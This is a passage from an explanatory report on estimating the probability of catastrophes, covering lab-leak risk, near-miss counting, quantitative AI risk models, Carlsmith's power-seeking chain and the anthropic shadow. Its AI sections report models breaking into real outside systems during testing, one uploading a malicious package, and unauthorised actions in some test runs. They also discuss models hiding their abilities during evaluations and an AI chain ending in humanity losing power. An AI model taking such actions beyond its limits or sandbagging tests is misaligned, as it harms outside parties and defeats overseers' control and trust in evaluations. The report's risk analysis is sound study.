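The first five adjustments make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the other three make its spread 20,000 times less likely. The largest adjustments have the least data behind them. Fouchier wrote that nobody had measured how well the individual safety measures work, and he assumed a combined factor of ten for them. He based the factor of 100 for quarantine on the roughly 100 contacts an adult has in five days, which quarantine would cut to at most one.

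In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that Fouchier had inferred a rate below one in 2,044 laboratory-years from zero viral infections. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three in 2,044, or about 0.15%, which is almost the same as their original 0.2%. The true bound would be higher still, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories that work at other biosafety levels or on bacteria.

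They also accused him of counting some protections twice. Many of the workers in the American records had already been vaccinated or were treated promptly after exposure, so the 0.2% partly reflects those measures. They thought clinical data suggested that shedding was reduced by a factor of five to eight instead of 100.

Their most damaging objection is that safeguards can fail together from a shared cause. Drugs and quarantine, which Fouchier credits with a combined 500-fold reduction, both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research*, cites an estimate that 5% to 15% of laboratory escapes would go undetected. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, neither measure helps in those cases, so together they can reduce the risk at most tenfold. In 2014, workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention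 sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories three times because they wrongly believed it was safe. After such a mistake, the original laboratory's cabinets, vaccines and training do not protect people at the destination.

Fouchier is right that an average over American laboratories may overstate the risk in an unusually careful one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that an assessment should make some allowance for this. Their own inputs are also uncertain, because four infections are compatible with a rate from about 0.05% to 0.5%, and the range for uncontrolled spread comes from models. The American records include 11 infections across all biosafety levels, and *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none spread to a second person. However, this is weak evidence about influenza because none of the 11 involved a virus.

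Even so, the compromise is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure than to Fouchier's. After adjusting for the smaller staff, Fouchier's tenfold safety factor and an eightfold reduction for vaccines and drugs, the risk would still be more than 100,000 times his estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that when an estimated probability is as low as his, the chance that the model is wrong may be higher than the estimate.

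Later work also gives much higher figures than Fouchier's. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites Lynn Klotz's estimate of about a 2.5% chance that one of 14 laboratories working on such viruses would cause a pandemic in five years. That is about 0.04% per laboratory-year, within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that puts the yearly chance at 0.002% to 0.1% for all such research in the United States.

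Cohen and colleagues also simulated what happens after one worker catches a virus like the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, 42% of the simulations produced an outbreak of at least 50 infections. Testing staff five times a week and isolating infected workers after a day lowered this to 12%, a 3.5-fold reduction that does not depend on anyone noticing the accident. The virus and precautions differ from Fouchier's, but his factor of 100 for quarantine looks optimistic by comparison.

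### Counting near misses

A near miss is an event that went part of the way along a chain and stopped. Since 1979 the NRC has run a programme that scores such events at American reactors as "accident precursors". Analysts take the failures that happened as given and use the plant's event trees to calculate the score, which is the chance that the rest of the chain would have followed. Dividing the sum of the scores by the number of reactor-years gives an estimate of the accident rate. If incidents over 500 reactor-years have scores that total 0.1, the estimated rate is 0.1/500, or one core-damaging accident in 5,000 reactor-years, even if none has happened.

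The weaknesses of the trees carry over to the scores. In the two-pump example, suppose the first pump fails in an emergency and the second works. The chance that the second would also have failed is one in 100 if the pumps fail independently, but about one in nine if a tenth of their failures share a cause.

Gordon Woo, who helped to bring structured elicitation to volcanology, argues for using near misses more widely, because short records usually contain no rare disasters. Beard and colleagues illustrate his argument with asteroids of a size that has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year. There is a 67% chance that a century of records would contain no impact, and an analyst who counted only impacts would then put the best estimate of the probability at zero.

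Close passes provide more information. A circle with ten times the Earth's radius has 100 times the area, so, ignoring gravity, about one in 100 asteroids that cross it will hit the planet. At the true rate, about 40 would cross it in a century. An analyst who observed 40 would estimate the yearly chance of an impact at 0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 0.5%. Using only the absence of impacts, the analyst could conclude from the rule of three only that the chance is below 3%.

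Geometry gives the chance that a close pass becomes an impact, but there is no comparable way to calculate the chance that a political crisis becomes a war. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer, estimated the probability of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. The historical record gives some indication of how often such crises begin, but no frequency for the last steps, because no crisis between nuclear powers has yet led to a nuclear war.

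Suppose a crisis of this kind happens once in 50 years, has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that such use has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. The yearly chance of full-scale war is then between 0.02% and 0.5%. This 25-fold range comes entirely from the two probabilities that somebody had to judge. Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because two independent quantities are unlikely both to be at the ends of their ranges. They also note that Hellman openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming "alarmist", so his estimate partly reflects how he expected readers to react.

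Judging how close a near miss came to catastrophe therefore requires an estimate. Two historians who agree on every event of October 1962 may still put the chance of war at one in three and one in 100, and their final answers will differ by a factor of 33. Ten crises without a war suggest that crises are common, but they also suggest, by the rule of three, that the chance of any one crisis ending in war is below about 30%. An analyst who uses them to raise the estimated probability of a crisis must also use them to limit the estimated probability that a crisis leads to war.

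## Quantitative risk models for AI

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly limit what a model can do, such as how well it performs on a hacking test, whereas aviation regulators limit how often accidents can happen. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) aims to make limits of that kind possible for AI. The method makes the probabilities in an event chain depend on an AI model's test scores. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, first applied it to AI-assisted cybercrime, which is common enough to have left records.

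### Choosing a scenario and splitting it into steps

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Standard lists of each give 560 combinations. The researchers discard implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence firm, and favour those that are already common or in which AI should help. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) settled on nine, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a state. For each, they estimate

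expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step in an attack. The researchers take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 types. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but a detailed chain leaves out routes the analyst did not think of. Experts may also picture different routes, so the product of their estimates may not describe any real attack.

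### The baseline without AI

The researchers next estimate each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Their published example concerns gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their files, and demand a ransom. Multiplying the best guesses gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

| Input | Best guess | What comes from records | What comes from judgement |
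|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (range 1 to 40) | Membership of one large criminal network, industry surveys | Size of the other networks, share of members in ten-person gangs |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75 to 500) | Victim counts and convictions, for successful attacks only | Working days per attempt, number of failures |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Scattered figures on companies' defences | The probability of each step |
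| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Company surveys of ransoms and recovery costs | Choice between surveys that disagree up to fourfold |
| Effect of AI | | Scores on two tests | Everything that links a score to an attack |

Even the inputs with records depend heavily on assumptions. To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues started from one network that had about 190 members at its peak. They assumed that three networks had 150 members each and five had 50 each, for a total of 700, and kept only the fractions that fitted the scenario, which left 10 gangs. For the number of attempts, an estimate based on working days gave 150 a year and one based on past attacks gave 350, so they chose 200. The 6.4% is the product of their best guesses for nine steps, each between 50% and 90%. Victims rarely report failed attacks, so there is little data to check those guesses against.

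The researchers checked their total against the $813 million in ransom payments that a firm that traces cryptocurrency counted in 2024. If everyone in the trade earned as much as the members of these gangs, payments worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on another guess, that about 3,000 people do this work.

An outside specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is a good idea, but the test was very small. A reviewer who misses more than half of such errors could still catch three out of three by chance.

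### From test scores to attacks

To estimate how AI changes each input, the researchers needed a measure of what AI can do. They preferred benchmarks to trials with human volunteers, which cost more and go out of date with each new model. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts questions of the form "if this is the hardest task an AI can solve, how likely is a gang with that AI to complete this step?"

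There are no records linking performance on the puzzles to real crimes, so the answers rest entirely on judgement. The benchmarks are also sometimes a poor match for the skills a crime requires. Neither tests negotiation, for example. The researchers linked the gangs' success in extorting payment to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, and they acknowledge that the fit is not ideal.

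Each scenario requires 50 estimates from each expert, in two rounds under the IDEA protocol. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to do the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario for comparison.

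The final step combines the uncertainties. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies them. Taking all the values from one person keeps a pessimist's answers together. After 100,000 draws, the simulated experts' answers for the ransomware scenario gave these yearly losses:

| AI available to the gangs | 5% of draws below | Most likely value | 5% of draws above |
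|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of autumn 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest tasks in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is not comparable to the $102 million baseline, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the table describes a lopsided distribution whose average is far above its most likely value. When the researchers compared averages, they found that the best models of autumn 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios.

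In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the loss. The simulated experts had argued that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down. Part of the fall is also an artefact of how the method turns a range into an average. For quantities such as the number of gangs, it uses

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even if the most likely value stays the same. For example, a range of 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10 has an average of 13.5. Narrowing the range to 5 to 15 lowers the average by a quarter, to 10. If the averages of all four inputs fell by this much, the expected loss would fall by 70%.

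For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies the inputs, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nobody scored either group on seed questions, and the computer weights every expert equally.

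A more serious limitation for catastrophes is that the experts estimate average losses. Murray and colleagues accept that this probably understates the total when a few enormous events cause most of the damage, as in wars, and they recommend modelling the tail separately. The cyber study does not do this. It estimates losses from ransomware in an ordinary year and is not designed to estimate the probability of an attack a thousand times worse.

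### Scarce experts and simulated ones

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed methods like this one. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos helped to write both the paper and SaferAI's methodology, but the paper openly discusses the methodology's problems.

Few people know both AI and a field such as virology or cybersecurity well enough to give useful estimates. Superforecasters might fill some of the gap, but nobody has shown that they can judge how much a given AI skill would help with one step of an attack. Extending the models to new domains is harder still. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent of the MITRE catalogue for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Even in cybersecurity, the baseline of attacks made without AI is disappearing as criminals adopt it.

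Workshop participants were divided over simulated experts. They are cheap and available in any number, and some studies have found that their estimates correlate well with human ones. But they reflect their training data, and there are no catastrophes to check their answers against. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, since a language model would be helping to judge the danger of systems like itself. The cyber study, for example, used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score to define the best AI then available, and used the same model to estimate how much damage such an AI could do.

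Murray and colleagues describe another shared error that would affect every step at once. If a model hides its abilities during tests, or the testers fail to bring them out, every estimate based on its scores will be too low, just as one flood can disable every backup pump. They expect the probability of this error to matter more than any other number in the risk models.

Researchers usually test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happens, but they can't yet do this for models of AI catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the chain of events instead, for instance with trials that measure how much AI helps novices complete one step. They also point out that a handful of scenarios covers only part of the danger, so their total risk is best read as a lower bound. A lower bound is enough to compare defences, but deciding whether a system is safe requires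 an upper bound.

### Six premises about losing control

The cyber model starts from crimes that people commit every day. Murray and colleagues note that there is no non-AI baseline for AI systems escaping human control. There is also no record of how often the first step in such an escape happens. An analyst can still write down the chain of events, but has to estimate every probability by judgement.

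The best-known quantitative model of AI risk comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand how power would help them. The paper assigns a probability to each of a series of premises, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

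| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
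| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the resulting figure of about 5% "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the estimate to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could be confident that their own estimate for any of these premises was right to within ten points.

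### How a similar chain gives 1.6%

Alex Bates, in *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), used ranges instead of single numbers in a similar chain and arrived at about 1.6%. This estimate is lower largely because of how Bates summarised the results, so it does not show that accounting for uncertainty lowers the estimated risk.

Suppose a chain has six premises, each equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, for an average of 60%. If the premises are independent, the average of the possible products is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, the same result as using 60% for every premise. But the uncertainty skews the distribution. The median is only 2.0%, the product of three high premises and three low ones, and the minority of combinations with at least four high premises supplies more than 80% of the average.

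Bates reported the geometric mean of the odds, which is also close to the middle of such a distribution and is again 2.0% in this example. Some forecasters favour it for combining different people's opinions because one extreme answer affects it less. But when one person is uncertain about a single future event, the ordinary average is the right probability, for the same reason that a forecaster unsure of the return period of super-eruptions should average the probabilities. Someone who held the beliefs in this example and bet at odds equivalent to 2.0% would expect to lose money.

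Bates's approach shows that the danger may be concentrated in a few kinds of future, so finding out which premises hold could be very valuable. It also shows why the links between premises matter. If the probabilities of all six premises in the example are high together or low together, the average risk rises from 4.7% to 27%, even though each probability still averages 60%. Such a link is plausible for AI, because if researchers understand advanced systems poorly, safe versions will be harder to build and failures harder to correct.

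### Does adding premises push the answer down?

A common objection to long chains of premises is that almost any conclusion looks unlikely once it is divided into enough steps. People hesitate to give a premise 95% or 99%, and the shortfalls compound. For example, six premises at 60% each give 4.7%. If each premise is split in two, each half needs a probability of about 77% to keep the result the same. Someone who cautiously gave each half 70% would get 1.4%.

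Splitting a list of alternatives has the opposite effect, as it may have had with the Delphi study's 24 categories of AI risk. An analyst's choice between "and" and "or" can therefore raise or lower the estimate before anyone considers the evidence. A chain can also give too low an estimate because it covers only one route. Carlsmith's covers only power-seeking AI and leaves out, for example, people who use AI to make weapons.

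The objection does not show that 5% is too low. Carlsmith knew of the problem and added an appendix to guard against it. One safeguard is to also estimate the probability of the conclusion directly and, if the two answers differ, look for the premise responsible. The product of the probabilities deserves little trust on its own, but the separate premises help people find where they disagree, such as on how difficult it is to build safe systems.

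### Precursors without a denominator

There are no AI catastrophes to count, but near misses could in principle supply some of the missing probabilities. Jackson and colleagues wrote that possible precursors of AI catastrophes "are not well documented". Documentation improved in the summer of 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems in the four incidents that followed a testing partner's configuration error. The test instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

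These events resemble the early part of a loss-of-control chain, in which an AI system acts outside its permitted limits and affects the real world. One input missing for the method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for reactor precursors is each incident's probability of ending in catastrophe. Reactor analysts calculate this from the plant's event tree, but no such tree exists for an uncontrolled AI agent on the internet. The incidents themselves provide little help, because from four that stopped short of catastrophe we can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 53% of such incidents would end in one.

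Estimating a rate also requires a denominator. If an analyst judged that each of the four incidents had a one in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, these probabilities would total 0.004, but it is unclear what to divide that total by. One candidate is the 9.2 million transcripts Anthropic reviewed. Another is the number of hacking tests that accidentally had internet access, which would give a rate many times higher. Dividing by time would give a yearly figure, but the number of AI agents at work is changing too fast for one year's rate to apply to the next.

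The number of incidents is also uncertain. Because all four had the same cause, they may count as a single event, like the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima. That would cut the estimated rate to a quarter and make it even less certain. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, both from 2026, report similar incidents with other developers' models, which suggests that the behaviour is not peculiar to Claude.

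The UK AI Security Institute's exercise comes closest to usable data because it reports the total number of runs. Unauthorised actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs, which implies a rate between about 10% and 36%. An analyst could use this rate as one conditional probability in a chain, but it applies only to the conditions of that exercise, so the analyst would also need to know how often similar conditions arise elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues suggest a confidential reporting system run by a neutral body, like NASA's for aviation. It would help most if it also recorded how many agents ran without incident.

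### A low risk that depends on limited abilities

Anthropic does not publish a probability of catastrophe, but it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low" as of July 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that rating in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

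How much a low risk estimate rises as models become more capable depends on why it was low. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 1% chance that such a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards then fail. The risk is 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 5%, even though its aims and safeguards are no worse. If the original 0.1% had come from strong safeguards instead, greater capability would have raised the risk much less, unless it also helped the model defeat the safeguards.

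METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A "low" rating for the models of July 2026 is therefore a poor starting point for estimating the risk from their successors.

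## What can be inferred from an event that has never happened

Anatomically modern humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that fact to put an upper bound on the chance of extinction from all natural causes combined. Adding up the risks from asteroids, super-eruptions and other known hazards could miss one that nobody has thought of, but survival is evidence about unknown hazards too.

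### Survival as evidence

If extinction has a constant yearly rate μ, the Poisson model gives the chance of surviving for t years:

P(survival) = exp(−μt)

At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is below one in a million (μt ≈ 14.3). At 1 in 87,000, it is about one in ten (μt ≈ 2.3). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The rule of three, which uses a 5% cutoff, gives an upper bound of 1 in 67,000.

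Older starting dates give lower bounds.

| Record of survival | Length | Rate that gives a 1 in 10 chance of survival | Rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

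The last row is the least reliable guide to our own species, because the genus survived even though several of its species, such as *Homo erectus*, died out.

Other species provide a check. Fossil estimates put the extinction rate of mammals at up to 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. The mammal rate and these lifespans both imply a yearly extinction risk well below 1 in 87,000.

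Super-eruptions can be more frequent than the upper bounds on human extinction because they don't necessarily kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the rate of super-eruptions, one every 17,000 years, exceeds even the most cautious bound, but 1 in 17,000 per year is slightly below that bound of 1 in 14,000. It does exceed the bound of 1 in 87,000. Humans survived the Toba super-eruption, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

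### Why the bound does not cover new technologies

The calculation limits the average rate over the whole 200,000 years, so a danger that appeared recently barely affects it. Suppose a new weapon had carried a 1% yearly risk of extinction for the past 80 years. Humanity would have had a 45% chance of surviving those years, so its survival would not be surprising. Averaged over 200,000 years, the weapon would have added only 1 in 250,000 a year, well within the bound. Applied to those 80 years alone, the rule of three would show only that the yearly risk was below about 4%.

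The bound therefore applies only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined throughout human history, so it doesn't cover nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI. It can still help with natural hazards that modern life has made worse. For example, anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year must also claim that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made such diseases at least 14 times more dangerous.

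Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are now probably larger than natural ones, although they admit this is much more speculative. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, his lower figure gives a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year.

### The anthropic shadow

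People can never find human extinction in their own past, because it would have left nobody to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this observation selection effect makes the record understate the risk. They call the hidden part of the past the anthropic shadow.

Their model is simple enough to work through with 1,000 imaginary planets. Each has a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a given million years, and each eruption leaves its inhabitants a 10% chance of survival. About 500 planets escape an eruption and 50 survive one, so 550 still have inhabitants. Only 50 of those 550, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was one in two. If P is the chance of an eruption and Q the chance of surviving it, the true chance exceeds the share that survivors see by a factor of

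(1 − P + PQ)/Q

In this example the factor is 5.5, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust an estimate based on past frequencies for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

The argument has been applied to asteroids, super-eruptions and exploding stars, wherever scientists estimate their frequency mainly from traces on Earth. No geologist could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, because the impact would have wiped out our ancestors. Craters on the Moon would avoid this problem, but scientists cannot date enough of them precisely. Telescope searches avoid it because they count the asteroids themselves.

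Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the anthropic shadow undermined their bound. They assumed that a species takes a random amount of time to develop the ability to study its past. Even if that typically took far longer than 200,000 years, the bound would loosen only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. If the extinction rate were high, nearly all surviving observers would have developed this ability unusually early and would see a short history behind them, so a long history would still be evidence of a low rate.

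The protection disappears if the ability always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because every observer then sees a long history whatever the rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Signs of modern behaviour, such as artwork and advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing varied.

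### Using the date when the Earth formed

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that the selection effect could not distort. For most of the disasters they considered, which would destroy or sterilise whole planets, other planets and stars provide this evidence. For example, no other planet in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole, and people on Earth would generally have survived to notice if one had.

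Vacuum decay is harder to rule out this way. In this hypothetical disaster, empty space changes to a state of lower energy, and the change spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Nobody could see it happen elsewhere before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would have lasted that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. The chance that an observer's planet formed at time t is proportional to

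f(t) × exp(−t/τ)

where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form and τ is the average time between catastrophes. With τ below 2.5 billion years, an observer would have less than a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. With τ below 1.1 billion years, the chance would be less than 0.1%. They concluded that such catastrophes strike any one place less than about once in a billion years.

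The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that the argument fails for most disasters. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so a planet that forms late has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as one that forms early. Its formation date therefore does not show how great the danger is. The objection does not apply to vacuum decay, which would prevent later planets from forming. In the extended version of their article, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay.

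### Thomas's case against the shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction was needed. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate implies, but their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

In the eruption model, suppose a planet has lasted 11 periods and had one eruption, which its inhabitants survived. The chance of surviving any eruption is again 10%. The inhabitants want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11, as the record suggests, or 1 in 2, as the factor of 5.5 would imply.

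| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by a factor of 281 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by a factor of 3.9 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by a factor of 72 |

All the evidence together favours the observed frequency by a factor of 72, the same factor as for a coin that lands heads once in 11 tosses. The deadliness of eruptions doesn't change this ratio, because it lowers the probabilities in the bottom row by the same factor in both columns. Anyone who looks only at the middle row will wrongly conclude that the record understates the danger. Thomas compares this mistake to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor reads a test result without considering how common the disease is.

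Thomas argues that the survival of life on Earth is evidence about eruptions, even though people on Earth could not have observed anything else. Imagine a Martian who has watched the Earth throughout and would be alive whatever happened there. The Martian could have seen life on Earth end, so it can clearly treat life's survival as evidence. An Earthling who knows the same facts about the Earth's past should draw the same conclusion about eruptions, because being the Earthling rather than the Martian adds no information about volcanoes.

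On this analysis, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' original bound holds even if observers take a fixed 200,000 years to develop. They had treated humans' survival for long enough to become observers as background, when it is part of the evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom's indirect method also made their result weaker than necessary. Thomas works directly from the fact that the Earth's region of space has survived for 13.7 billion years, which raises the 95% lower limit on τ from 2.5 billion to 4.5 billion years.

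Thomas acknowledges that one premise is bound to be controversial, namely that people should match their confidence to the known chances in ordinary situations, even when the outcome affects how many observers will exist. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes several rival rules. The self-indication assumption favours theories that made one's own existence more likely, usually those with many observers. The self-sampling assumption treats a person as a random draw from some class of observers, so the answer can depend on who belongs to the class. Brewer and colleagues propose a rule that combines existence with random selection, and argue that the choice of class does not affect the main conclusions if the class is large enough. Their examples concern life elsewhere in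 the universe, not the anthropic shadow.

The disagreement over these rules does not by itself support the anthropic shadow. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay by Toby Crisford, finds that the effect also disappears under the self-indication assumption. To restore it, we would need a reason to ignore the top row of the table, for example by comparing ourselves only with observers whose planets have lasted as long as ours. Doing so ignores the fact that a high rate would leave very few such observers, and it is hard to see a good reason for it. Beard and colleagues list the shadow among the problems with historical records and note that most estimates ignore it, but if Thomas is right, this omission does not make those estimates any worse.

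### The chance that the argument is wrong

Survival gives only loose bounds, so scientists who want to show that a risk is tiny usually rely on theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X, if A) × P(A) + P(X, if not A) × P(not A)

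A safety report supplies only P(X, if A). Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the catastrophe would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the total is

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001

or just over one in a million. That is 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 articles. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

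"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible errors in a risk estimate into three kinds: a wrong theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay supplied more heat. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 understood the relevant physics, but their model neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

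### Particle colliders

Physicists faced this problem when critics asked whether their experiments could destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), near New York, collides atomic nuclei at almost the speed of light. One fear was that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the planet into the same kind of matter.

The main reassurance that a particle collider would not cause a catastrophe came from cosmic rays, particles from space that hit the Moon and other bodies at even higher energies and have not destroyed the Moon. But the debris from a cosmic-ray collision moves fast, while a collider could leave slow debris that is more likely to react with ordinary matter. To account for this difference, physicists made a longer argument about collisions in deep space and the formation of stars, and put the risk below 2 in a billion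 for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from colliders even lower, at less than one in a trillion. They combined their limit of one natural catastrophe in a billion years with the assumption that nature triggers such events at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do. Kent objected that the most cautious assumptions support a factor of only ten, and that nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being right was far below one in a trillion.

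Ord and colleagues cite the anthropic shadow as a proven flaw in RHIC's safety case that went unnoticed for five years while the collider ran. If Thomas is right, the physicists were entitled to use the Earth's survival as evidence, and the correction was the mistake. Either way, experts reasoned wrongly about the safety of the whole planet.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, changed repeatedly. In 1999, physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, then relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once, until a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004.

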